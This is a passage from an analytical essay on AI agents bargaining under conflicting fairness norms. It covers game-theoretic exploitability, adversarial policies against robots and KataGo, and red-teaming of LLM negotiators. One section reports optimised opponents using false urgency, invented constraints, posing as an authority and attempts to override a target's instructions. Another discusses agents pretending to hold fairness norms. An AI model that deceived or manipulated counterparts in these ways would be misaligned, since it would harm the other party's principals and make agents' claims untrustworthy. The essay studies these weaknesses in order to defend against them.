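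One policy for Agent 1 in the repeated asymmetric game is to always play B. If Agent 2 also plays B, Agent 1 gets 4 and Agent 2 gets 1 per round. If Agent 2 plays S, both get 0. Agent 2 gains nothing by playing S, so this policy has zero exploitability.

The second policy starts with B but switches to S if Agent 2 keeps playing S. With a partner that plays B, it gives the same (4, 1). But Agent 2 can now get 2 per round instead of 1 by insisting on S, which leaves Agent 1 with 2 instead of 4. Apart from the rounds lost before the switch, the exploitability is 1 per round.

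Both policies produce the same moves when Agent 2 cooperates on B. Under the first policy, B is an equilibrium because of how Agent 1 would respond if Agent 2 insisted on S. The second policy rewards Agent 2 for insisting on S, so B, the agreement Agent 1 prefers, is no longer an equilibrium.

Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness, where robustness means being able to cooperate with partners that follow different norms. In their example, an agent that accepts either the utilitarian or the inequity-averse function ends up following the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. The partner doesn't have to be hostile or know that it is benefiting. A partner that learned only one norm in training will insist on it because it can't follow any other.

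### Two rigid agents, or two flexible ones

Suppose each company must choose between a rigid agent, which accepts only the rule that favours its principal, and a flexible agent, which accepts both rules. The following payoffs per round are an illustration that ignores the rounds lost while agents switch:

| | Agent 2 rigid | Agent 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 rigid** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

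In their earlier working draft, Stastny and colleagues obtained the same payoffs by letting agents announce their sets of welfare functions before play. If the sets overlap, both agents use a function drawn at random from the overlap; otherwise, each uses a default policy. Two flexible agents therefore settle on B and S half the time each, for average payoffs of (3, 1.5).

This is a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each company most wants its own agent to be rigid and the other's to be flexible. The outcome is worst for both companies if neither agent gives way.

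Two flexible agents are not an equilibrium, because either company could do better by deploying a rigid agent. Agent 1's company would raise its payoff from 3 to 4, and Agent 2's would raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2. One rigid agent and one flexible agent are an equilibrium, because the flexible agent would get 0 if it became rigid too. The draft's conclusion that flexible strategies "are not played in equilibrium" is therefore true only when both agents are flexible.

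There are two such equilibria, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the same as for matching on B and matching on S in the original game. The companies' preferences therefore still conflict, and they now have to settle which agent should be flexible.

Levi and colleagues list Chicken as one of the games where two agents using the Stackelberg strategy don't reach an equilibrium. In the table, each agent would choose to be rigid because it expects the other to respond by being flexible, and both would get 0.

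The game also has an equilibrium in which each company randomly chooses a rigid agent with probability 1/3. Agent 1 gains 1 by being rigid instead of flexible if Agent 2 is flexible, and loses 2 if Agent 2 is rigid. For Agent 2, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 1. In both cases, being rigid and being flexible have the same expected payoff when the other agent is rigid with probability 1/3, so neither company can do better by changing its choice alone. Both agents are rigid in 1 case in 9, and the talks then fail.

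The expected payoffs are about 2.67 for Agent 1 and 1.33 for Agent 2. Each is one ninth less than the agent would get if both were always flexible, but twice what it would get without the option of being flexible. In the random equilibrium of the original game, where each agent picks either B or S, Agent 1 plays B with probability 2/3 and Agent 2 plays S with probability 2/3. They mismatch 5/9 of the time and expect payoffs of 1.33 and 0.67.

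The result also depends on how bad failure is. If a failed deal cost each side 10 instead of leaving both at 0, Agent 2 would be rigid only one time in 13 and Agent 1 one time in 23, and talks would fail about once in 300 cases. This low failure rate is reassuring only if companies reach this equilibrium. If two companies each overestimate the other's willingness to give way, their talks could fail much more often.

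In their 2021 paper, Stastny and colleagues state that an agent can switch from amTFT(w) to amTFT(W) without making either side worse off, as long as W still includes w. In the same illustrative table, this is true if the partner is rigid, but if the partner is flexible, switching from rigid to flexible lowers Agent 1's payoff from 4 to 3. A company that expects mostly flexible partners therefore has a reason to keep its own agent rigid.

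### Being slightly less flexible

A company can choose something between complete rigidity and an even draw. Stastny and colleagues note that an amTFT(W) agent could put more probability on the welfare function it prefers, but that this would make it less robust with partners that prefer another one. To calculate how large the effect can be, suppose that both agents draw a move in the first round, draw again after each mismatch, and keep to the first move on which they match.

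| Chance that Agent 1 draws B | Chance that Agent 2 draws S | Average rounds lost | Chance of settling on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 9 | 0% |

If Agent 2 draws evenly, Agent 1 can lean towards B and get its way nine times out of ten without losing any more rounds. Agent 2 has the same incentive to lean towards S. If both lean equally hard, each is back to an even chance of getting its way, but they lose 4.6 rounds on average instead of 1. If Agent 2 is rigid, an Agent 1 that leans towards B loses nine rounds on average before it accepts S.

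The announcement protocol avoids these lost rounds but has a similar weakness. Stastny and colleagues note in their draft that agents will disagree about which random draw to use, since Agent 1 would prefer one that selects B more often. The draw can also be inefficient, because in some games a middle outcome is better for both agents than a lottery between their favourites, and a protocol that only chooses between complete welfare functions may miss it.

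### How much robustness is possible without exploitability

The equilibrium conditions show how far an agent can accommodate a partner without rewarding it for insisting. Let πᵘ be an equilibrium that maximises the utilitarian function and πᵉ one that maximises the egalitarian function. In the asymmetric game, they pay (4, 1) and (2, 2). If Agent 1 uses its part of πᵘ and Agent 2 uses its part of πᵉ, then

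V₁(π₁ᵘ, π₂ᵉ) ≤ V₁(πᵉ) = 2 and V₂(π₁ᵘ, π₂ᵉ) ≤ V₂(πᵘ) = 1.

Both limits follow from the earlier result that an agent in cross-play can't get more than it would under its partner's norm.

If instead Agent 1 is egalitarian and Agent 2 is utilitarian, the same result sets limits of 4 for Agent 1 and 2 for Agent 2. No outcome in the game gives either agent more than its limit, so the equilibrium conditions don't rule anything out.

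Suppose Agent 1 aims for S but will switch to B if Agent 2 insists on it. Agent 2 can't exploit this, because insisting on B would lower its own payoff from 2 to 1. An agent can therefore safely adapt to a partner whose norm would give the partner less than the agent was already willing to give. The tradeoff arises only when the norm would give the partner more.

When each agent insists on its favourite norm, the limits are 2 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2. Every Pareto-optimal outcome gives at least one agent more than its limit. If the agents settle on B, Agent 1 gets 4, so Agent 2's egalitarian agreement is exploitable. If they settle on S, Agent 2 gets 2, so Agent 1's utilitarian agreement is exploitable. If they flip a fair coin to choose between B and S, both agreements are exploitable. Two agents with these aims therefore can't always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome unless at least one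 of them is exploitable.

The agents can still do much better than 0. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with some way to coordinate might reach the limits themselves. For example, they could match on B in a third of the rounds, match on S in another third, and deliberately fail to match in the rest. Agent 1 would then average (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2, and Agent 2 would average (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.

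Neither agent would then gain by insisting. If Agent 2 goes along with the utilitarian agreement, it gets 1 per round, and if it insists on the egalitarian norm, the rotation also gives it 1. Agent 1 likewise gets 2 either way. The rotation gives each agent two thirds of what a fair coin would, and the wasted rounds remove any gain from insisting. An agent could also create this waste by refusing some unfavourable demands at random, which a later section examines.

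This calculation ignores discounting and requires both agents to know the same rotation. Two companies that haven't agreed on a welfare function may not have agreed on a rotation either. Without an agreed rotation or similar mechanism, agents that follow equilibrium policies can end up far below the limits. For example, the utilitarian and egalitarian amTFT(w) agents got 0.

### Is giving way really exploitation?

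Suppose Agent 1 prefers B but gives way to an agent that always plays S. By giving way, Agent 1 earns its principal 2 per round instead of 0. It seems odd to call this exploitation, since Agent 1 did the best it could with that partner, and an egalitarian would add that both agents received the same amount.

Whether flexibility harmed Agent 1's principal depends on what Agent 2's company would have done if Agent 1 had been inflexible. If that company sincerely believes in equal shares, or its agent never learned another norm, it would have deployed the same rigid agent whatever Agent 1 was like. In that case, Agent 1's flexibility gained its principal 2 and did it no harm.

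But suppose Agent 2's company cares only about profit and knows how Agent 1 will respond. If Agent 1 never gives way, the company does best to deploy an agent that plays B, and Agent 1 gets 4. If Agent 1 is flexible, the company does best to deploy an agent that insists on S, and Agent 1 gets 2. Agent 1's principal therefore loses 2 per round because Agent 1 is flexible, even though giving way was the best reply once the two agents met.

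A company usually faces a mixture of both cases. Let s be the share of partners that are rigid whatever Agent 1 does, and suppose the rest know Agent 1's policy and respond to it in their own interest. If Agent 1 is flexible, it gets 2 from every partner. If it is rigid, it gets 4 from the partners that respond and 0 from the rigid ones, an average of 4(1 − s). Agent 1 therefore does better by being flexible if s is above one half. The same threshold applies to Agent 2, which gets 1 if flexible and an average of 2(1 − s) if rigid.

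The objection is therefore strongest for agents that meet many sincere or inflexible partners, and weakest for agents whose behaviour other companies can study in advance. There is some evidence that learning agents find ways to exploit adaptive ones. In the experiments with in-context learning agents described earlier, an agent trained against an adaptive one learned to extort a larger share of the reward. The amTFT(W) experiments don't test this, because none of the partners learned to exploit a flexible agent. They show only that a flexible agent gives way to a rigid one.

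Exploitability is defined here only in terms of payoffs, so calling an agent exploitable does not imply that its partner has done something wrong. The term applies equally whether the partner is a company that is bluffing or one that sincerely considers its demand fair.

### When both agents want the same thing

Flexibility doesn't expose an agent to exploitation if the agents' interests are identical. The draft by Stastny and colleagues also applies its announcement protocol to Pure Coordination, a game in which both agents get 1 if they choose the same option, whichever it is. An agent that announces it will accept both options always gets 1, while an agent that announces only one gets 0 if its partner accepts only the other. The partner can't gain by insisting on one option, because both give it the same payoff.

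The agents may still have to work out which convention is best. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, studied games in which two agents always receive the same reward but some conventions pay more than others. An agent that adopts its partner's convention immediately may get stuck with a poor one, even if the partner could have followed a better one. The paper proposes a training method with three stages:

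1. Many agents train in self-play, and each learns a fixed convention. A program groups them by how well they do with one another in cross-play.
2. A second set of agents learns to adapt, but each trains with partners from only some of the groups. These agents can follow several conventions but not all of them.
3. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive agents, without being told which kind of partner it has.

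To do well, the final agent has to find out what its partner can do. It learns to try a high-reward convention first and to adapt to its partner if the partner doesn't follow it.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, two agents try to match on one of eight actions over twenty rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object together using one of five manufacturing methods. The table shows the scores when every convention had a different value, as percentages of the highest possible reward. Many partners could not reach that reward because they did not know the best convention. The ConventionPlay scores are for one of the two grouping methods in the paper.

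| Game | Fixed partners: best other method | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other method | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In their summary, Sriraman and colleagues report that when conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and loses 0 to 5 per cent with fixed ones. The losses can be somewhat larger. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best other method scored 81.3. Each score is an average over five training runs, and Task-Relay results varied considerably between runs.

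ConventionPlay agents lose some reward with fixed partners because they need time to discover that a partner won't change. When the partner in the matching game always used the worst convention, agents trained with most other methods adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay agents held out for three to six. Holding out worked more often with partners that could adapt for longer.

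The large gain in Task-Relay has a different cause. Agents trained in other ways often waited for each other to commit to a manufacturing method, so neither made progress. Two flexible agents can therefore fail even when their interests don't conflict, if neither commits first.

In these games, a partner that gives way to a better convention benefits as much as the agent that steered it there. In a bargaining problem, the two would not benefit equally. Suppose the agents play 20 rounds of the asymmetric game, and Agent 1 insists on B but will switch to S if Agent 2 hasn't given way after five rounds. If Agent 2 gives way immediately, Agent 1 gets a total of 80, rather than the average of 60 it would get if both followed a fair coin. If Agent 2 never gives way, Agent 1 gets 30, rather than the 40 it would have got by accepting S from the start.

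Holding out for five rounds is therefore worthwhile if more than a third of partners give way immediately. Staying rigid for all 20 rounds is worthwhile only if more than two thirds do, because Agent 1 would get nothing from a rigid partner. Rigid partners can thus exploit a flexible agent, and so can another flexible agent that gives way a little later. If both companies reason this way and train their agents to hold out for five rounds, the agents will lose at least those five rounds before either gives way.

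## How normative disagreement differs from adversarial attack

An agent can lose half its payoff when its partner insists on a different norm, even if the partner insists only because it never learned another. An adversary searches for ways to profit from or damage a particular agent. Someone who sees only the agent's poor result may not be able to tell which it met. But researchers test for the two problems in different ways, and a defence against one may be useless against the other.

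### Opponents trained to beat one agent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze agents that had learned to control simulated robots through self-play, then let a new agent learn by trial and error to beat them. The new agent could play as many games as it needed against the frozen one, but it could not inspect the frozen agent's parameters. Freezing the target makes the attacker's task easier because the target cannot adapt. It is also realistic, since companies often test an agent and then deploy it without further training.

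In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. An adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 per cent, despite training for less than 3 per cent as long as the runner. It never stood up, but fell to the ground in contorted positions, and seeing these made the runner move badly. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. Further training protected the runner from this adversary, but repeating the search for adversaries produced another that could beat it.

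The best-known target of such attacks is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversary from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. In this attack, KataGo loses a ring-shaped group of stones because it misjudges the group's safety. The adversary is otherwise a weak player, and according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), human amateurs beat it easily.

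Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training. The original adversary stopped winning, but a new one won 91 per cent of games with a different trick. After the developer added positions from that trick too, another adversary still won 56 per cent, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.
- For nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final version rarely lost to the earlier adversaries. A new adversary then beat it in 81 per cent of games, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.
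- The researchers built a Go program on a different type of neural network. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable setting for defending an agent. An adversary can make only legal moves, and playing well against ordinary opponents doesn't conflict with playing well against hostile ones. In a bargaining problem the two can conflict, because flexibility that helps an agent with honest partners also rewards partners that insist on their own terms.

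### Comparing the two failures

| | Normative disagreement | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the failure | Both agents, each by following its own norm | The counterpart, by finding a weakness |
| What the other side wants | A deal on terms it considers fair | Its own profit or the agent's loss |
| What the other side needs to know about the agent | Nothing | Usually a lot, often from many trial games |
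| How researchers test for it | Cross-play with independently trained partners | A search for the most profitable or damaging opponent |
| What helps | A shared rule, or the ability to follow several | Repairing weaknesses and refusing bad deals |

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a failure between two AI drivers that involved no attack and benefited neither driver. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, following American practice, and another to move left, following what they describe as the Indian convention. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training.

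Cross-play measures an agent's average performance with a sample of partners, so it can miss a weakness that few partners would expose. The robot runner would have looked safe in a test with random and motionless blockers. A search for the worst opponent can find a partner that would reduce an agent's payoff to 0, but it doesn't show how often the agent will meet such a partner. The search would find one for any agent that always plays B in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, because the agent gets 0 when its partner plays S.

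The remedies also differ in who can apply them. A company can look for and repair weaknesses in its own agent without other companies' agreement, but a shared rule requires them to adopt it too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared environments, where several organisations accept common rules, from open ones, where no central authority governs the agents. The common rules of a shared environment could include a norm for dividing gains. In an open environment, an agent may meet both adversaries and unfamiliar agents with different norms, and has to cope with them on its own.

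Hammond and colleagues classify the two kinds of risk along different lines. They sort failures by the agents' goals:

- miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate;
- conflict, when agents with different goals fail to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome;
- collusion, when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, such as hidden information and difficulties with commitment, that can contribute to any of these failures. Incompatible norms appear under both miscoordination and conflict. The asymmetric game belongs under conflict because the two principals want different outcomes. Attacks that exploit an agent's vulnerabilities belong mainly under one of the risk factors, multi-agent security. Extortion appears under conflict, since a threat can work against an agent with no technical flaw.

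### The safest policy against any opponent

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual aim of robust training as choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. For an agent with a partner, this means Agent 1 should choose the policy π₁ that maximizes the lowest value of V₁(π₁, π₂) over all partner policies π₂. One might expect an agent that can withstand any adversary to also cope with a well-meaning partner that follows a different norm.

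This is easy to calculate for one round of the asymmetric game, where the payoffs are (4, 1) if both agents play B, (2, 2) if both play S, and (0, 0) if they mismatch. If Agent 1 plays B with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p against a partner that plays B and 2(1 − p) against one that plays S. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, and Agent 1's expected payoff is then 4/3 whatever its partner does. If Agent 2 plays B with probability q, its expected payoff is q when Agent 1 plays B and 2(1 − q) when Agent 1 plays S. Its safest choice is q = 2/3, which guarantees it an expected payoff of 2/3.

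When two agents with these policies meet, both play B with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and both play S with the same probability. They therefore coordinate only 4 times in 9, and each gets exactly its guaranteed payoff. A shared fair coin would give them 3 and 1.5, which is 2.25 times as much for each. (The minimax payoffs of 2 and 1 given earlier are higher than these guarantees because they assumed a punisher that always makes the same move. A punisher that mixes its moves can hold its partner to 4/3 or 2/3.)

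The safest policies don't form an equilibrium. If Agent 2 plays B two thirds of the time, Agent 1 does better by always playing B, for an expected payoff of 8/3. If Agent 1 plays S two thirds of the time, Agent 2 does better by always playing S, for an expected payoff of 4/3. If both switch at once, they never match.

Robustness could instead mean zero exploitability. Always playing B meets this standard, yet it fails completely with an honest egalitarian. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two meanings of robustness lead to the same policies. Hammond and colleagues point out that an equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a certain payoff even if the opponent departs from the equilibrium. Equilibrium policies in games with shared interests carry no such guarantee.

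Unpredictability protects an agent from an opponent that wants to outguess it. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), language models played a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to Claude Haiku 5.5's choices earned 25.8 per cent more than it would have in equilibrium, and one fitted to GPT-6 Luna's earned 23.6 per cent more. When the models could use a randomiser, the differences fell to −1.5 and 3.7 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. But in the asymmetric game, the partner wants to match the agent's choice, so unpredictability harms them both.

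In a long game, an agent can guarantee itself a minimum average payoff and still adapt to its partner's norm. Agent 1 could start with B, switch to S after a few mismatches, and fall back on the safe mixture if the mismatches continue. It would then coordinate with partners that always play B or always play S, and no opponent could hold its average payoff much below 4/3. But training for the worst case teaches an agent to use the safe mixture, which provides the guarantee, without giving it any particular reason to learn to try S, which lets it follow another norm.

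### When the worst opponent simply refuses

Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because they reasoned that in a collaborative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that the most damaging partner in a cooperative game is one that refuses to cooperate, even at its own expense. Training against such a partner teaches an agent nothing, because no response would help.

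Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the agent chooses A or B. Its partner has a good reply to A, a good reply to B, and a third action that makes both players lose a point whatever the agent does. An ordinary adversary always takes the third action. They instead require the adversary to be rational, meaning its policy must be the best reply to at least one policy the agent could have. This rules out the third action, so the adversary can do harm only by choosing the good reply to A when the agent plays B, or the reverse. The agent's best defence is to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it half a point on average.

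To enforce this requirement in training, their method gives the adversary a second partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns to earn as much as it can with the manipulator, so its behaviour always makes sense with at least one partner. The manipulator learns to behave so that the adversary does badly with the real target. In popular cooperative games, this method produced agents that coped better with varied partners than existing methods.

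In the asymmetric game, a partner that always plays S passes the test for rationality, because S is the best reply to S. The other move is also a best reply to something, so the requirement rules out no opponents in a single round, and the safest policy still leads to a match only 4 times in 9. The method is more useful in longer games, where an agent has time to learn which behaviour its partner does well with and adopt it. Lauffer and colleagues also use it to train groups of agents that succeed in self-play but fail in cross-play. Such agents tend to sabotage games with outsiders unless the rationality requirement is added, in which case they learn different ways of playing. This would make them useful partners for testing whether an agent can handle unfamiliar conventions.

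Measures of exploitability can have a norm built into them. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained language models with a penalty for being exploitable, which they estimate as

e(π) = the average, over a fixed set of adversaries o, of u(o, π) − u_fair.

Here u(o, π) is what adversary o earns against the agent, and u_fair is a baseline. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card version of poker, both trained models reduced this measure to zero. Poker is zero-sum, so few would dispute the baseline. In negotiation, the baseline is a fair split. Suppose a company applied the measure to the asymmetric game and used the utilitarian outcome, in which Agent 2 gets 1, as the baseline. An Agent 2 that earned 2 by insisting on S would count as an exploiter, even if it sincerely believed in equal shares. It would not count as one if the baseline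 were the egalitarian outcome. The measure also averages over a fixed set of adversaries, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a more successful adversary outside the set.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

Conversely, an agent flexible enough to deal with other norms will not necessarily withstand attacks, though its flexibility may give it some protection. For example, the algorithm amTFT(W) can switch between the welfare functions in a set W. If every function in W recommends only deals that beat the disagreement outcome, a correctly working agent should never accept a deal that leaves it worse off than walking away. However, an adversary can attack how the agent estimates a deal's value.

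*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage such attacks can do. In its main game, two language-model agents have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 units. A deal costs each agent 30, so their combined gain is 40. Both get 0 if they don't agree. The researchers kept one agent fixed and repeatedly revised the other's instructions. In each round, they produced variations of the current instructions, tried them in several games, and kept the most profitable ones. They selected only for profit, and nobody told the agent being optimized to deceive.

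The table shows averages over 20 games per model. Surplus is an agent's share minus its cost. The last column shows the result of a defence described below.

| Target model | Opponent's surplus before search | Opponent's surplus after search | Target's surplus after search | Target's surplus with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
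| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the agents divided the gains almost equally. Afterwards, the opponent's surplus was 18.85 to 44.50 higher. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent took 95 of the 100 units. The target received 5 units against a cost of 30, a loss of 25 that it could have avoided by refusing the deal.

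In GPT-5.2's row, the two surpluses add up to 26 instead of 40, which would happen if only 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal. The average loss in those 13 deals would be about 20, nearly as bad as GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-5.2 seems to have limited its losses mainly by failing to reach a deal in about a third of its games, and only slightly by getting better terms in the others.

Yielding to another norm of fairness would not have produced these losses. The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all give each side a surplus of 20 here. The utilitarian sum is 40 for every division, so it does not rule out one that gives the opponent 65 and the target −25. But Stastny and colleagues define normative disagreement as a dispute about mutually beneficial outcomes, which excludes any deal that leaves one side worse off than no deal. An agent that accepts such a deal has made a mistake by its own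 principal's standard, whichever norm the other side follows.

The reverse inference doesn't work. If the opponent had ended up with a surplus of 35 and the target with 5, both would have gained from the deal, but we couldn't tell from the payoffs whether the split came from manipulation or from a sincere view that the opponent's company needed the money more.

According to Wang and colleagues, most of the tactics that emerged looked like ordinary hard bargaining rather than the tricks people use to override a chatbot's instructions. The opponents created false urgency, claimed constraints that did not exist, and misdescribed the rules or the scoring. But some posed as an authority or tried to override the target's instructions. Opponents also gained from optimisation in the other three games: an auction, a sale, and a joint contribution to a public project.

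Norm-adaptive agents could be especially vulnerable to false claims of this kind because they have to draw conclusions from what their partners do and say. The robot experiments show a simpler version of this problem. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Ignoring the blocker protected the runner from manipulation but made it worse at the ordinary game. An agent that ignored its partner in a bargaining problem would likewise avoid being misled about the partner's norm, but it would be unable to follow that norm.

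For the defence in the table, Wang and colleagues showed each target model the games in which it had done worst, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the list to its instructions. All six models then had a positive surplus against the same opponent, though still much less than the 20 that an equal division would give them. When the researchers searched for new opponents, most of the defended models held up in early tests, which is more encouraging than the results in Go. But these figures don't measure how the defended agents would treat honest partners, and an agent that has learned to distrust every unusual claim may also turn down a sincere egalitarian.

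### Language models that concede too easily

A counterpart can sometimes get good terms from a language model without deceiving it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In one version of the game, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the highest possible gains and groups of language-model agents 62 per cent. People proposed trades that looked fair, which others often rejected, whereas the models offered more generous trades, which other models usually accepted. The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. People and models never played each other, so the study doesn't show how much the models would have lost by being generous to a tougher counterpart.

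Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *SODE*. They paired small open models with extortionate partners in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a partner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, while taking a larger share of the gains. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating and were reluctant to retaliate. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined cooperation that would have earned more later. A short reminder to consider the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more likely to return cooperation.

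A more favourable result comes from *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), in which language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 well-known strategies and did at least as well as tit-for-tat, one of the best of them. The models started by cooperating, retaliated when provoked, and forgave. But none of the 240 strategies had learned from playing against them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an agent did learn this way. It trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, did badly at first, and began to exploit the model after about 50 training steps. GPT-5 nano had the same weakness.

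The same paper describes an agent that resisted this treatment. Training with a method called Advantage Alignment had given it a policy similar to tit-for-tat. A new agent trained against it learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned the highest reward. This is good evidence that an agent can be both cooperative and hard to exploit when everyone can tell what counts as cooperation. In a bargaining problem, however, such an agent might mistake following a different norm for defection.

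Some models also give weight to things that should not affect a deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model negotiators could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this knowledge to get better terms. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports the same dependence on opening offers in the most advanced models of the time. A counterpart could exploit this by opening with an extreme demand, and might do even better by describing the demand as fair.

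### Pretended norms

Suppose Agent 2 in the asymmetric game cares only about its own payoff. It can always play S and announce that it believes in equal shares. This is a pretended norm, a selfish demand that an agent presents as a sincere view of fairness. Its moves are the same as a sincere egalitarian's in every round. If half of all agents that behave this way are sincere, a partner that has watched Agent 2 play S a hundred times should still think the chance that it is sincere is one half.

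*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which language-model negotiators improved their payoffs by 20 per cent with tactics such as pretending to be desperate. Pretending to have a principle is a different tactic, but it also aims to make a demand seem justified.

Impartiality limits what an agent can plausibly pretend, since it rules out demands such as always playing S in the earlier game with outcomes (15, 10) and (1, 11). But the asymmetric game allows several impartial rules, and a selfish agent can choose whichever gives it the highest payoff. It can also misreport its payoffs, and Stastny and colleagues acknowledge well-known obstacles to getting people to disclose their preferences honestly.

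Watching the agent in the other role provides better evidence, but a selfish agent might accept the smaller payoff there to protect its reputation. Suppose partners go along with any impartial rule an agent follows in both roles, and the agent plays as Agent 1 in a fraction r of its games. If it claims to be egalitarian, it earns 2 in every game. If it claims to be utilitarian, it earns 4 as Agent 1 and 1 as Agent 2, an average of 1 + 3r. A selfish agent therefore earns more by pretending to be egalitarian whenever r is below one third.

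A company that is nearly always in Agent 2's position therefore loses little by passing the test on the rare occasions when it comes up. If the roles were equally common, a selfish company would earn more by following the utilitarian rule, averaging 2.5, so it would have reason to follow the rule faithfully in both roles. Its partners might then not care about its motives, since they would benefit from the rule as often as it did. An agent's behavior is most informative when following the rule lowers its payoff and it could not have expected to make up the loss later. For the same reason, a rule is more credible if a company publishes it before knowing which side of its deals it will be on.

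What the agent says is weaker evidence, and language models differ in how well they judge it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested seven models by having users challenge their answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. It measured how well each model told these cases apart with a statistic called d′, which is zero for a model that concedes equally often in both. The GPT-6 models did best, scoring between 1.5 and 1.8. At 1.5, a model with no overall bias towards conceding or holding firm would give in to about 77 per cent of users who were right and 23 per cent of those who were wrong. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models scored below 0.9 and were too ready to concede in general.

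When users added a reference that the model could not check, these four models conceded more readily and became worse at telling the two cases apart. An appeal to a principle of fairness might have a similar effect in a negotiation, though nobody tested that here. The models' task was also easier in one respect, because their questions had correct answers and a model could compare the user's claim with its own reasoning. A negotiating agent cannot determine whether another company sincerely believes in equal shares by reasoning about the game.

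An agent might find out whether its partner's appeal to a norm is sincere by inspecting the partner. Reading the partner's instructions would expose the pretence if they said to invoke equal shares only when this was profitable. With a copy of the partner, the agent could test it in both roles before making a deal. But a company that shares a copy of its agent also lets an adversary practise against it. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems to make new kinds of mutual transparency possible, but describe many of the existing results as still very much theoretical.

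## How a committed minority can change a group's convention

A deployed agent may deal with hundreds of others, and what it learns from one partner can change how it treats the next. A few agents that never change their behaviour can therefore shift a whole group to their convention, including agents they never meet. As in the pairs discussed earlier, the flexible agents adapt to the rigid ones, but in a group they also pass the change on to each other.

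### The naming game

Researchers study this process with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a version with these steps:

1. The game picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
2. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
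3. Both agents see what the other chose and add it to their memory, which holds only their last few meetings.
4. The game picks another pair.

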